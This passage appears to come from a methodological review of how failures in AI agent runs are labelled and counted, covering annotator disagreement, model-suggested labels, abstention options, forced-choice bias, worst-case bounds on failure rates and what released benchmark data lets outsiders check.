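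| About whether the run was anomalous | 22 | 22 |
| About the failure type only | 4 | 16 |
| About the onset only | Not labelled | 4 |
| How they ended | 18 by written rules, 8 by Annotator A's review | 24 with Annotator A's label, 18 with Annotator B's |

The audit has the higher rate of disputes mainly because the model had flagged 115 of the audit's 140 runs as anomalous, compared with 45 of the 300 runs in the other sample. The annotators therefore had more possible faults to disagree about.

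The two annotators disagreed on 22 of 300 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.621. These figures are possible only if one annotator called 43 runs anomalous and the other called 21 of those 43 anomalous and no others. Careless mistakes would have gone in both directions, so the annotators evidently saw similar things in the runs but set different thresholds for calling them anomalous. The final labels contain 25 anomalous runs, which means the annotator who flagged fewer runs prevailed in 18 of the 22 disputes.

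Written rules are a good remedy when annotators apply different thresholds. Liu and colleagues present their rules together with the five borderline patterns from the same 300 runs, so they may have written some of the rules after seeing the disputes. That is a normal way to improve guidelines, but two new annotators would have to apply the rules to fresh runs to test whether they work.

Annotator A decided the other eight disputes, which is less satisfactory because Annotator A was also a party to them. Annotator A may well have reconsidered some of the original labels, but a third person would have been a better judge. Sun and colleagues gave each disputed run in OSReward to two senior reviewers. Eight cases matter in a sample with so few anomalies. The opposite decisions would have left between 21 and 33 anomalous runs instead of 25, depending on which disputes they were.

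Every dispute in the 140-run audit ended with one of the two original labels and never with "the record doesn't show", although that may sometimes have been the right answer.

### Agreement on too little evidence

Reviewers can agree completely about something the record doesn't show. If three reviewers of Zhu and Pu's paired runs all default to blaming the later of the two possible origins, they will agree on every run and be wrong about half of them. Discussion will not help, because none of them has information the others lack.

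The crashed runs in Who&When show a milder version of this problem. The experts who checked the labels left in place the 21 that name an agent with no part in the crash, even though the evidence was in the raw logs.

A consensus shows that people reading the same record under the same instructions can reach one answer. This is good evidence that the instructions are workable, but weaker evidence that the answer is right. Two easy additions would make a consensus more informative. Reviewers could state separately, before any discussion, whether the record is sufficient to decide the question. The team could also keep the labels from before the discussion, because the final label doesn't show whether all three experts chose it immediately or two of them persuaded the third.

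Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, gave their annotators a way to decline. They collected 1,674 apparently failed runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Annotators could discard a run for one of five reasons, and recorded the reason instead of a label:

- The agent's answer was acceptable after all.
- The question or its reference answer was flawed.
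- The trace was incomplete.
- The decisive evidence never entered the trace, for example because every relevant page was unreachable.
- Several independent errors mattered about equally, so no single step established the failure.

They kept 1,243 runs and discarded 431, about a quarter. Discarding runs for the first two reasons corrects mistakes in the test itself, while the other three reasons apply when a complete label would have been partly invented. Liang and colleagues report only the total number of discards. A count for each reason would show how often people found the evidence insufficient.

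### Suggestions from a model

Runs in this dataset average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, so Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read each one first. The model received the correct answer along with the run and suggested a few places where the error might lie, with a reason and a failure type for each. Each run then went to only one of four annotators, who checked the suggestions, changed or rejected them if necessary, and wrote the final label.

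Giving annotators suggestions saves a lot of reading, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion seen. An annotator who finds a plausible error at message 40 may not look hard enough at message 12 to notice an earlier one. If only one annotator labels each run, nobody can measure how consistent the labels are. Measuring how much the suggestions influenced annotators also requires a sample that people labelled without them.

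Anchored labels could also favour models that reason like the one that made the suggestions. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose a suggesting model that was not among the three they tested, although one of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, belongs to the same family as that model. This does not seem to have helped it much, since with their auditing method it found the exact step in 39.9% of runs, behind GPT-5.5 at 44.9%.

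One alternative is to hide the model's opinion from reviewers. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes its review as blind. Its dataset, Trajel, contains 225 runs by agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks. A model judge and a human reviewer each checked the runs for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the record doesn't support. According to the detailed protocol, however, each reviewer's PDF included the model's evaluation. Reviewers were told to ignore it at first, form their own view, and then note whether they agreed.

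The blinding therefore depended on the reviewers' self-discipline. They did not just copy the model, because they reached a different verdict in 48 of 224 runs. When the reviewers and the model both found a hallucination, they chose exactly the same types in only 58% of cases. But these figures can't show whether reviewers would have disagreed more often without seeing the model's evaluation. They spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run, and reviewers are presumably most tempted to accept the model's answer when time is short.

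Software could enforce the instructions by hiding the model's evaluation until the reviewer has saved a first answer. The reviewer could then read the evaluation and revise the answer, and the software would keep both versions. This preserves the main benefit of a suggestion, which is that it may help the reviewer notice something they missed.

The same sequence would suit the packets in Asif and colleagues' benchmark, which show the judges' labels from the start. The labels' influence on the reviewer may partly cancel out when two judges disagree, but when they agree with low confidence, both labels push the reviewer towards the same answer.

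### Does an opt-out invite less effort?

Survey researchers have long argued over whether to offer a "no opinion" option, and their findings raise a serious objection to letting labellers abstain. Some think the option spares people without an opinion from inventing one. Others think it lets people who do have an opinion avoid the work of forming an answer, a behaviour known as satisficing.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) compared these views using nine experiments in three household surveys. The no-opinion option attracted the least educated respondents most. It was also more popular among respondents who made little effort, when people answered secretly instead of aloud, and when a question came late in the survey.

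Leaving out the no-opinion option did not make the data worse, judging by how consistent answers were over time and how they changed when the question was deliberately altered. If the option mainly filtered out invented opinions, the data should have been worse without it. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may not improve data quality and may hide some meaningful opinions.

*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) describes the satisficing view as conventional wisdom since that study, but sets out to reassess it. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* notes that later studies have continued to contradict one another. It also lists other reasons for choosing "don't know", including mixed feelings and failure to understand the question. In labelling, an abstention may similarly mean that the instructions are unclear.

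The findings about effort probably apply partly to reviewers, since a person labelling the hundredth run of the week alone resembles a respondent answering a late survey question in secret. The finding about data quality is harder to apply. A respondent who hesitates about a policy may still have a real leaning that a forced answer reveals. When a log entry is missing, forcing the reviewer to choose a label reveals nothing about the run.

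Removing the "unsure" option does not remove the temptation to take shortcuts. In Gold-300, a tired annotator who was not allowed to say "unsure" could have chosen "normal", by far the most common final label. That would be hard to detect, whereas an abstention is visible and someone can follow it up.

Three safeguards would make an opt-out harder to abuse.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason when they abstain makes abstaining take some work, and the reasons show what needs fixing. The discard conditions in *SearchAuditor* are a good model because they are specific. The form should also require a reason for every label, because people will choose "normal" if it takes one click and "unclear" takes a paragraph.

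A second reader can settle cases that the first person gave up on too early. In Who&When, all three experts discussed every label that one of them doubted. Having to explain their doubts to each other should also discourage labellers from the kind of avoidance that Krosnick and colleagues found when people answered in secret.

A careful reader with plenty of time can audit abstentions by reviewing a random sample of them. If that reader quickly settles most of the sample from the same record the labellers saw, the labellers are abstaining too readily. A rise in abstentions towards the end of each session would be another warning sign.

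The trajectory projects discussed here use some of these safeguards but do not compare results with and without them, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by taking runs with known causes and hiding the decisive field in half of them. They could randomly assign annotators to a form with no opt-out, a free opt-out or an opt-out that requires a reason. With a good form, annotators would label the intact runs correctly and abstain on the others.

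### The 866 unresolved runs

Liu and colleagues do not report that humans resolved any of the 866 runs in OpenClawBench's review tier. They keep these runs for audits and future changes to the failure types, and advise against using them for training or testing unless a later review gives them accepted labels. Their 440 human-labelled runs come from the released high-confidence data, not the review tier.

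The first labels came from a model that worked in four stages. Liu and colleagues then had a model relabel pools of runs that included 712 of the 866 in this tier, using a single prompt. Any run that received a high-confidence label could enter the released data. This may have resolved some cases correctly, especially those where the original annotation was merely malformed, but it left to a model the judgement that humans were meant to make.

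One person could feasibly read all 866 runs, though it would take roughly 115 to 173 hours at Trajel's pace of 8 to 12 minutes per run. The three Who&When experts spent a total of 84 hours on 184 longer and harder cases. A random sample of 100 runs would take 13 to 20 hours, enough to estimate roughly how many runs a person can settle and how many need better logs or a new failure type.

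## Effects on reported failure rates

OpenClawBench has no published human verdicts on its 866 unresolved runs, so anyone who reports a failure rate has to decide how to count them. When labellers must choose a label for every run, each labeller makes that decision privately, one run at a time. Either way, the decision can change the failure rate by more than the difference between two agents' rates.

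### How forced choice shifts a rate

The model of forced choice introduced earlier, O = F(Eθ), makes the effect easy to calculate. Without slips of attention (E), the reported labels (O) depend only on which labels raters find reasonable (θ) and how they pick one of them (F):

O = Fθ.

Suppose that, on average over a batch of runs, 20% of raters accept only "failure", 50% accept only "normal" and 30% accept both.

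| Labels the rater accepts | Share of raters (θ) | Picks "failure" (F) | Picks "normal" (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "failure" | 20% | always | never |
| Only "normal" | 50% | never | always |
| Both | 30% | with probability p | with probability 1 − p |

The reported failure rate is then

0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × p = 0.20 + 0.30p.

The reported failure rate is 47% if the undecided raters pick "failure" 90% of the time, and 23% if they pick it 10% of the time.

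If p were 0.5, this batch would produce a reported failure rate of 35%. A batch in which 35% of raters accept only "failure" and 65% accept only "normal" would produce the same rate. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many values of θ can fit the same forced-choice data.

The two OpenClawBench annotators, who had no "unsure" option, separately labeled the same 300 runs. One labeled 14.3% of the runs anomalous and the other 7.0%, and adjudication settled on 8.3%.

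Forced choice can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose raters accept only "failure" for 30% of agent A's runs and both labels for 10%, while the figures for agent B are 20% and 40%. Let p be the fraction of runs accepting both labels that raters mark "failure" when forced to choose. If p is 0.9, the reported failure rates are 39% for A and 56% for B. If p is 0.1, they are 31% and 24%. The order switches when p is one third, and the forced-choice data don't show whether p was above or below that value.

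### Response sets

The toxicity experiment described earlier covered a single rating task. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 11 tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by validating against forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, in which raters select every label they find reasonable.

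In an earlier version of the study, which used eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on a summary-fluency task by one measure of agreement with forced-choice labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. When a model answered that a summary was not fluent, the probability that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

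Guerdan and colleagues call this probability β. Applied to agent runs, β is the share of raters who would also have accepted "failure" among those who picked "normal". Knowing it is enough to correct the rate:

share who accept "failure" = reported rate + β × (1 − reported rate).

In the batch above, β is about 6% when the reported rate is 47%, and about 35% when the reported rate is 23%. The formula gives 50% in both cases, which is the 20% who accept only "failure" plus the 30% who accept both.

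A team with existing forced-choice labels can therefore correct them by collecting both forced-choice ratings and response sets for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as response sets for every item. For new data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "Maybe" option where possible and collecting response sets otherwise. They note that response sets may require more thought from raters and so cost more.

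The 31% figure depends on assumptions about the human raters. They had answered only in the forced-choice format, so the study simulated their response sets using a range of values for β. The model also assumes that all raters resolve doubt in the same way, which doesn't seem to be true of the two OpenClawBench annotators. The tasks involved judging properties of text, such as relevance and factual consistency, rather than agent runs.

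Response sets for trajectories also don't always show why a rater selected both labels. A rater who thinks both labels fit a complete record will select both, but a rater who can't decide because half the log is missing may do the same. Looking for more of the log would help only in the second case, which is another reason to ask raters separately whether the record is sufficient.

### A default of "incorrect"

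A project can also fix p in advance. For *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled the steps of runs by coding agents. They were instructed to mark any ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as "incorrect" and to note the ambiguity. In the model this sets p to 1, so the example batch would have a failure rate of 50%.

A fixed default is better than leaving the choice to each annotator because two annotators who both notice the ambiguity will give the same label, and readers will know in which direction the count is biased. The ambiguity notes would also allow a recount without the ambiguous steps, but the notes are not among the contents that Li and colleagues list for each benchmark record.

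Marking doubtful steps as incorrect by default does not change which runs count as failed, because test suites determine that. It does raise the number of steps labelled incorrect. It may also move the labelled start of a failure earlier, because annotators trace each failure backwards until the preceding steps contain no error. Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the step that started the failure. This is fairly good agreement, but it doesn't show how often they used the default.

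Li and colleagues make an exception for setup steps that fail for outside reasons, such as a network timeout. These steps count as incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem, which annotators check by entering the environment where the agent worked. This takes more work than applying a default label, but the label is then based on evidence rather than a guess. By contrast, the instructions for model judges encourage them to find more errors, by having them assume that a run may contain several incorrect steps and keep looking after they find one. The judges must still give evidence for each label.

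The choice of runs has a larger effect on any failure rate calculated from this dataset. After removing timeouts and damaged runs, Li and colleagues had 5,284 left. They then dropped 1,958 successful runs with fewer than ten steps, because short successes reveal little about failure. This step alone multiplied the share of failures by 1.6. Dropping these runs is reasonable for a benchmark about locating errors, but it makes the data unsuitable for estimating how often coding agents fail.

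### Does a review tier prevent label inflation?

Liu and colleagues write that review routing "prevents label inflation". This is plausible, because a labeller who can't refer a risky but unclear run to review will sometimes choose the nearest failure type. But they did not run their pipeline without the review tier, so they did not directly measure how much inflation it prevents.

Forcing all 866 runs in the tier into failure types would increase the number of passing runs with an anomaly label, currently 2,904, by at most 30%. Their share of all passing runs would rise from 9.3% to at most 12.1%. These maximums assume that all 866 runs passed and that none is already in the count.

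The second assumption may be wrong, because the labels behind the 2,904 cover the whole corpus, including the review tier. If the 2,904 already include some of the 866, the review tier kept doubtful labels out of the accepted data but not out of the headline rate. If they include all 866, excluding those would lower the rate to 6.7%.

Comparing the two rounds of labelling comes closer to testing the effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that produced the silver labels, labelled most of the corpus twice, first in four stages with a route to review and then with the simpler single prompt. After the first round, at most 9.7% of all runs had an anomaly label, assuming all 129 failed runs had one. In the second round, at least 12.9% of the scoreable test runs received a high-confidence anomaly label. The simpler procedure therefore flagged runs at a rate at least about a third higher.

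This result is consistent with the claim, but the review tier can't fully explain it. Even if the first round had assigned a failure type to all 866 runs, its rate would have been at most 12.5%. The two rounds also differed in their instructions and number of checks, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

A better test would need little new work, because the second round relabelled 712 of the 866 runs. Counting the anomaly labels among those 712, at any level of confidence, would show how often the model assigns one when it has to choose. Human readers could then check a sample of those labels to see how many the evidence supports.

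### Inflation among the accepted labels

Most of the inflation seems to come from outside the review tier, judging by the 300 runs with independent human labels. The model's silver labels for these runs had all passed the confidence filter, yet 45 runs were labeled anomalous and the final human verdict confirmed only 25 of them. The other 20 were false positives, and the model missed none of the anomalies that people found. It overstated the anomaly rate by 6.7 percentage points (15.0% instead of 8.3%), while the whole review tier is only 2.8% of the corpus.

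The separate audit of 140 runs also found errors in one direction only, but far fewer. People confirmed 103 of 115 anomaly labels, or 90%, compared with 56% in the sample of 300. The audit oversampled the rarer failure types, which could have made its labels easier or harder to confirm. But weighting its results by how common each type is in the test data still gives 86%, so the mix of types explains little of the difference.

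Of the 2,646 labelled test runs, 391 (14.8%) have an anomaly label. The failure rate would be 12.7% if people confirmed 86% of these labels, but 8.2% if they confirmed 56%.

Runs in which the agent wrote something before resolving an ambiguity may account for much of the disagreement. They make up about a third of the anomaly labels in the test data, so one would expect about 15 among the 45 flagged runs, but the final human labels contain only three. In the audit, people agreed that 20 of 25 such runs were anomalous. Either the audit happened to contain clearer cases, or the annotators applied the written rules more strictly in one sample than in the other. The excess of 20 therefore depends partly on how readily people call a run anomalous. One of the two annotators of the 300 runs had flagged 43, almost as many as the model.

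### What a written guide changes

Models that receive only brief instructions flag many more runs. GPT-5.4 predicted an anomaly in 41.6% of the 2,646 test runs, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, did so in 49.8%. Both found 81% of the runs labeled anomalous, but most of the runs they flagged were labeled normal. A team that used either model to measure its agents' failure rate would have reported about three times the rate in the silver labels, which is itself too high by the human standard.

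The written guide to the failure types brought models closer to the human labels, largely by reducing false alarms. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report on the 300 human-labelled runs, of which 25 are anomalous.

| Model | Flagged without guide | Flagged with guide | Correct flags without guide | Correct flags with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 122 | 54 | 21 | 22 |
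| MiniMax-M3 | 94 | 46 | 18 | 25 |
| Kimi-K3 | 62 | 42 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42 | 31 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 130 | 125 | 22 | 22 |

With the guide, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer runs, so its reported rate fell from 41% to 18%, yet it found one more real anomaly. The guide barely changed the results for Gemma 3 12B, which may be too weak to apply long instructions. Training on the silver labels worked better for that model, which then flagged 18.2% of the test runs and found 81% of the labelled anomalies.

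None of these models had a review option, so the improvement came entirely from clearer rules for a forced choice. For GPT-5.4, the guide lowered the rate by 23 percentage points, far more than a review tier of 2.8% could. This suggests writing the rules first and then using review for the cases they leave open. It doesn't show that review is unnecessary, because the pipeline sent runs to review only after a model had applied detailed guidelines, and a model with brief instructions might have referred many more.

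The guide can't correct every distortion. Even with it, all five models flagged more than 25 runs, the number marked anomalous in the final human labels. The scoring also forces a label, because it counts any output the software can't parse as "normal". This default lowers the reported rate, whereas the default in *CodeTracer* raises the number of errors. GPT-5.4 also gave a failure type that was not on the list in 392 of its answers on the test runs. Some of these may be variants of the official names, but others could describe faults that the five types don't cover, so it would be worth having someone read them.

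### Reporting a range

A rate that includes unresolved cases is more honest as a range. The lowest possible value counts every unresolved run as normal, and the highest counts every one as a failure. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as worst-case bounds, for surveys and other data with missing answers. With N runs in total, a labelled as failures and u unresolved,

a / N ≤ failure rate ≤ (a + u) / N.

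The OpenClawBench test pool has 3,029 scoreable runs. Of these, 391 have a high-confidence anomaly label, 2,255 have a high-confidence normal label and 383 have neither. At most 72 of the 383 came from the original review tier, so the confidence filter in the second round of labelling removed most of them. The bounds are

391 / 3,029 = 12.9% and (391 + 383) / 3,029 = 25.6%.

The published rate of 14.8% excludes the 383 runs from the denominator. This is equivalent to assuming that they contain anomalies at the same rate as the labelled runs, or about 57 anomalies. The true number may well be higher, because a model is probably less confident about borderline runs than about plainly normal ones. The same arithmetic produced the wide range given earlier for the failed runs in *PrefixGuard*.

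Bounds this wide can still show that one model has a higher anomaly rate than another. Among the labelled test runs, the anomaly rate is 20.3% for agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and 8.0% for those built on GLM-4.5-Air. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of unlabelled runs for each model, but if each had an equal share of the pool, it would have about 505 runs in total. The bounds would then be 17% to 33% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% to 16% for GLM-4.5-Air. These ranges do not overlap, so DeepSeek-R1 would have the higher rate regardless of how the unlabelled runs were labelled.

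The difference between GPT-OSS-20B (16.0%) and Qwen3.6-27B (13.5%) is less certain. Their bounds would be 14% to 24% and 11% to 26%, so the unlabelled runs could reverse the order. Readers can't tell from the published rates alone that this comparison is less certain than the other.

### Narrowing the range with a sample

Nobody has to read all 383 runs to obtain a much narrower range. If reviewers read a random sample of n unresolved runs and find m failures, the estimated rate is

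(a + u × m / n) / N.

Suppose they read 100 of the 383 and find 40 failures. The estimate for the whole group is 153 failures, which gives an overall rate of (391 + 153) / 3,029, or 18.0%. With q = m / n, the standard error of the sampled share is approximately

√[ q(1 − q) / (n − 1) × (1 − n / u) ].

The last factor reduces the error because the sample covers a substantial part of a small group. Here the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the share of failures among the unresolved runs is about 32% to 48%. The overall rate then lies between 16.9% and 19.0%.

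The next table shows how the range would shrink if 40% of the sampled runs were failures. The reading times assume Trajel's pace of 8 to 12 minutes per run.

| Unresolved runs reviewed | Range for the overall rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% to 25.6% | none |
| 50 | 16.3% to 19.6% | 7 to 10 hours |
| 100 | 16.9% to 19.0% | 13 to 20 hours |
| 200 | 17.4% to 18.6% | 27 to 40 hours |
| 383 | 18.0% | 51 to 77 hours |

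Reviewing the first 50 runs removes about three quarters of the uncertainty, and reviewing another 333 removes the rest. The sample has to be random, because if reviewers start with the runs that look easiest, the result describes only those runs.

Reviewers may also be unable to settle some runs. Suppose that of the 100 runs, they judge 30 to be failures and 50 to be normal, and leave 20 unresolved. The share of failures in the sample is then between 30% and 50%. After allowing for sampling error, the overall rate lies between 15.7% and 20.3%. This range is wider than before but still only about a third as wide as the original, and part of its width now comes from runs that reviewers could not settle.

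All these ranges take the existing labels as correct. Worst-case bounds allow for missing labels but not for wrong ones, and the sample of 300 suggests that many of the 391 anomaly labels would not survive a human reading. Combining human verdicts on the unresolved runs with silver labels for the rest also mixes two standards. It would be more consistent to have the same people read random samples from both groups and to weight the results by the size of each group:

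overall rate = (2,646 / 3,029) × rate among labelled runs + (383 / 3,029) × rate among unresolved runs.

The overall failure rate would be 12.3% if the labelled runs failed at the human rate of 8.3% and the unresolved ones failed at the invented rate of 40%. That is below the supposed minimum of 12.9%.

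## What outsiders can check

Anyone can recompute OpenClawBench's failure-rate bounds from its published counts. To check whether a particular run belongs in one of those counts, an outsider needs to see the run itself, the evidence the labeller cited, the rule the labeller applied, and who or what decided the label. If the case is unresolved, they also need to see why.

An outsider can relabel a run, but a different answer shows only that the two labellers disagree. It doesn't show whether the first labeller overlooked a step, read the rule differently or worked from a shorter record.

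### Tracing an error to its stage

The first round of labelling in OpenClawBench had four stages. Stage A determined whether a run needed a closer look and listed possible failure types. Stage B1 assigned a type and cited the steps that supported it. Stage B2 kept that type fixed and added the faulty stretch of steps, the onset, the severity and whether the agent could have recovered. Stage C checked that the parts agreed. A final merge assigned the run to a tier and recorded any repair or reason for review. Liu and colleagues preserved each stage's output so that someone could later trace a label to its source.

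The invented record below shows how this works for the locked-spreadsheet run.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Stage A, suggested types | Ignored error; write before resolving an ambiguity |
| Stage B1, type | Ignored error |
| Stage B1, evidence | Steps 3, 4 and 5 |
| Stage B2, span and onset | Steps 5 to 6, starting at step 5 |
| Stage B2, rationale | The agent saved a total before settling which spreadsheet to use. |
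| Stage C, issue | The rationale describes a different type from the one chosen. |
| Repairs | None |
| Tier | Review |
| Reason for review | Contradiction in the type |

The earlier rows suggest that B2 made the mistake. The tool returned an error at step 3 and the agent moved on at step 4, so B1 had evidence for its failure type. B2 should have located that failure but described another one, so Stage C was right to object. Someone who saw only the last two rows might instead conclude that the failure types overlap and need rewriting. A reviewer could probably settle this case in a few minutes.

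An auditor might also find out why B2 went wrong. Before labelling, software listed possible onsets for each run, including the first sign of an error and the first write to an external file. Here those would be steps 3 and 5, and B2 may have picked the wrong one. If many contradictions began this way, the team should change B2's instructions, and adding failure types would not help.

Liu and colleagues have not reported this kind of analysis because nobody has yet judged whether each stage's output was right or wrong. They kept the outputs, so the analysis is still possible.

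A record should also state which version of the instructions the labeller used. When Wang and colleagues tried their annotation protocol on 20 runs, they found 14 points where its vocabulary did not fit them. They revised the protocol and converted the 20 records to the new version. Without a version number, a reader could mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in how agents fail.

The records are easier to check than most model-written labels because every field that refers to a step must cite a specific step or line of the trace. The protocol, records and scripts are available, so a reader who doubts one of the model's answers can look up the line it cites.

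### What OpenClawBench released

Liu and colleagues describe a release with 26,503 labelled runs, human labels for 440 runs, the guide to the failure types, the labelling prompt and the code. Each run includes its steps, and each silver label comes with a type, an onset, the evidence steps, a rationale and the model's confidence. An outsider can open a run labelled "ignored error", read the cited steps and compare them with the guide.

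Other claims are harder to check.

| Claim | What an outsider needs | In the release described? |
|---|---|---|
| A released run is anomalous | Steps, cited evidence and guide | Yes |
| Silver labels mostly match human labels | The human-labelled runs | Yes |
| 9.33% of passing runs are anomalous | Oracle outcomes and labels for the whole corpus | No |
| 92.70% of high-risk passing runs are anomalous | The same, plus each run's risk group | No |
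| The steps faithfully reproduce the original session | Raw sessions | No |
| A run belonged in review | The review tier, with reasons and stage outputs | No |

The oracle outcomes are missing, but only 129 runs in the whole corpus failed, so an outsider who assumed that every released run passed would be wrong about at most 129 of them. However, those failed runs are the ones needed to study sound work that ends in failure.

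Outsiders cannot recompute the risk groups from the released files, because Liu and colleagues publish the scoring weights but leave out several inputs. The field for side effects is empty, the status of each tool call is missing, and the release has five event types instead of the 13 used in the original analysis. The team checked 100 steps and found the original event description correct for 99, but outsiders cannot repeat that check without the original categories and sessions.

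The released labels come from the second round, which used a single prompt, so an auditor can't trace an error through separate stages. If a label has the wrong onset, the auditor can read the rationale but can't see whether the model first chose the wrong type. The rationale may not help much, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

### The unresolved cases seen from outside

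Outsiders know that the review tier contains 866 runs and which conditions send a run there. They can't look up which runs these are, because none of the released label fields that Liu and colleagues list gives the tier or the reason for review.

Some of the 712 that the second round relabelled may be in the release, where they would look like every other run. The remaining 154 must be among the 4,761 runs that the release leaves out. According to an earlier description of the release, the label files included the 712 with a "needs review" tag, "for transparency". The current description covers only the high-confidence pool.

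The missing reasons are a bigger loss than the missing runs, because the published total of 866 is compatible with several different problems. If most of the cases had truncated records, the team should repair its log converter. If many fitted no failure type, that would suggest five types are too few. If one of the six agent models produced most of the cases, comparisons between the models would need more caution.

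Only Liu and colleagues can currently use the tier for audits or to improve the failure types. Others could start doing so with an 866-row file listing each run's identifier, agent model, reason for review and the issue that Stage C raised. The trajectories themselves would be more useful, because a stated reason can be wrong, as in the invented record.

### Logs that others can search

With the full logs, outsiders can find problems like the hidden crashes in Who&When. Wang and colleagues noticed the crashes by chance and could then search every run for them because the raw text was public.

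Someone cleaning the dataset could easily have removed the provider's error message. Readers would then have seen a final answer and the name of an agent at fault, with no sign that the answer came from the harness.

A similar search of OpenClawBench would only partly work. Anyone can look for error messages in the released steps. But if the conversion dropped a message, or made text from the harness look like an agent's reply, outsiders would need the raw session to find out. Liu and colleagues kept links from the converted runs to the original files, but they withhold both the links and the files.

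Publishing complete traces is practical for at least some projects. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, which tests agents on everyday online tasks, provides full execution traces for every model run on its first version so that others can re-grade them. But someone still has to examine the traces. Who&When appeared in 2025, and Wang and colleagues didn't report the crashes until November 2026.

### The model's proposal and the person's decision

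An auditor also needs to know whether a person chose the label or just accepted a suggested one. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and engineering practice, Jarmak (2026) recommends keeping humans in control of assigning causes and designing failure records for a sceptical reader.

"Unresolved" is the correct verdict when the evidence cannot separate two causes. A labeller who gives this verdict is claiming that the record fits at least two explanations, and outsiders can test that claim. The labeller should name those explanations and say what evidence would decide between them. Suppose a labeller can't tell whether the office assistant opened the older spreadsheet or added up the revised one incorrectly. An outsider could overturn the verdict by finding the file server's access log and checking which spreadsheet was opened.

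The model's proposal and the signed human decision should have separate fields, and the decision should include who made it, when and on what evidence. If the decision overwrites the proposal, nobody can measure how often reviewers changed the model's answer. For example, readers know how often Trajel's reviewers disagreed with its model judge only because the team kept both verdicts.

Jarmak sorts the work done for the review into three categories that would also suit labels well. "Automated" work ran without prompting for each item. In "assisted" work, a system proposed or flagged material and a person decided. In "human" work, a person made the substantive choice without an automated verdict. By this standard, OpenClawBench's silver labels are automated, its Gold-300 labels are human, and the labels in *SearchAuditor* are assisted, because annotators started from a model's suggestions.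 Describing both Gold-300 and *SearchAuditor* as "human-labelled" would hide the risk that those suggestions anchored *SearchAuditor*'s annotators.

A reviewer's signature means little if the reviewer could not have decided differently. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where a person has control, so a reviewer who saw three turns of a long run should sign only for a judgement about those three turns. The reviewer's decision must also take effect. If a reviewer rejects a label but the export script still reads the field with the model's label, the rejected label enters the training data.

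Nobody will sign 26,503 labels individually, so for routine cases the decision field can stay empty and the label can stay marked as automated. Signatures matter most for disputed cases, samples used to test the labels, and unresolved cases that later receive a label.

### Privacy and storage

Full logs can expose secrets even when the tasks are artificial. OpenClawBench uses public benchmark prompts and contains no personal data, yet its trajectories included API keys and access tokens, which Liu and colleagues replaced with placeholders. Logs from a real office would also contain salaries, medical details and private messages, and a search for strings that look like keys would miss most of those.

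Redaction can also remove the evidence for a label. If an agent emailed the wrong customer, replacing both customers' names with "[NAME]" hides the mistake. Numbered placeholders such as "[NAME 1]" and "[NAME 2]" would keep it visible. Some cases will still be too sensitive to publish, but an independent reviewer could read them under a confidentiality agreement. The size of the human-review tier and the number of cases sent there for each reason can nearly always be public.

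Storage is a weaker reason for withholding text than for withholding screenshots and video, which need far more space. At 30 kilobytes per run, the text of all 31,264 OpenClawBench sessions would take less than a gigabyte. Checking logs for secrets takes staff time, which is probably a bigger obstacle than storage.

A team that can't publish its raw logs should still keep them. Jarmak describes a sensible arrangement for agents' memory, in which software builds a condensed store from a permanent, unchanged source record and can rebuild it when the format changes. The same applies to labels. If Liu and colleagues add a sixth failure type, they can reconsider the unresolved runs only if the evidence for that type survived the conversion.

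### Hiding failures in the review tier

A company can also misuse a review tier to understate its agent's failure rate. Suppose it tests the agent on 1,000 runs, and a careful reader would call 120 of them failures. The company labels 50 as failures and sends the other 70 to review as "ambiguous", and each referral may sound reasonable on its own. If it leaves those 70 out of the calculation, it can report 50 failures in 930 runs, or 5.4%, when the true rate is 12%.

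If a company publishes the size of the review tier, readers can count all 70 runs as failures and see that the failure rate could be as high as 12%. Without that number, they have no reason to doubt the 5.4%. Abolishing the tier would not stop a company from understating the rate, since it could label the same 70 runs "normal" and report 5.0%. Those runs would be harder to find among 950 normal ones than in a review tier of 70.

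Counts of runs sent to review, by agent and by reason, make selective referral easier to notice. If 7% of the company's own runs are in review, compared with 2% of a competitor's on the same tasks, readers should ask why. The cause may be innocent, such as longer runs that exceed the log limit, and readers could check the reasons for review to see whether most of the cases were truncated. An outside reader could then check a random sample of the cases. The company should not choose the sample, because it could pick only the cases that really are ambiguous.

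Nothing suggests that Liu and colleagues used their tier in this way, and they publish its size and the conditions for entering it. They don't break the count down by reason or by agent, which would be a more serious omission in a company's report on its own product. The company should also report how long cases have been in review, since it can postpone an embarrassing label indefinitely without assigning a false one.

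## Unresolved cases and held-out test data

A team that cannot settle a run's label still has to decide whether to train or test detectors on that run. A wrong label harms both training and testing. Suppose a labeller has to choose one failure type for the locked-spreadsheet run and picks "weak evidence" almost at random. A detector trained on that label learns to overlook the ignored error, and one tested on it is marked wrong for answering "ignored error", which is just as defensible.

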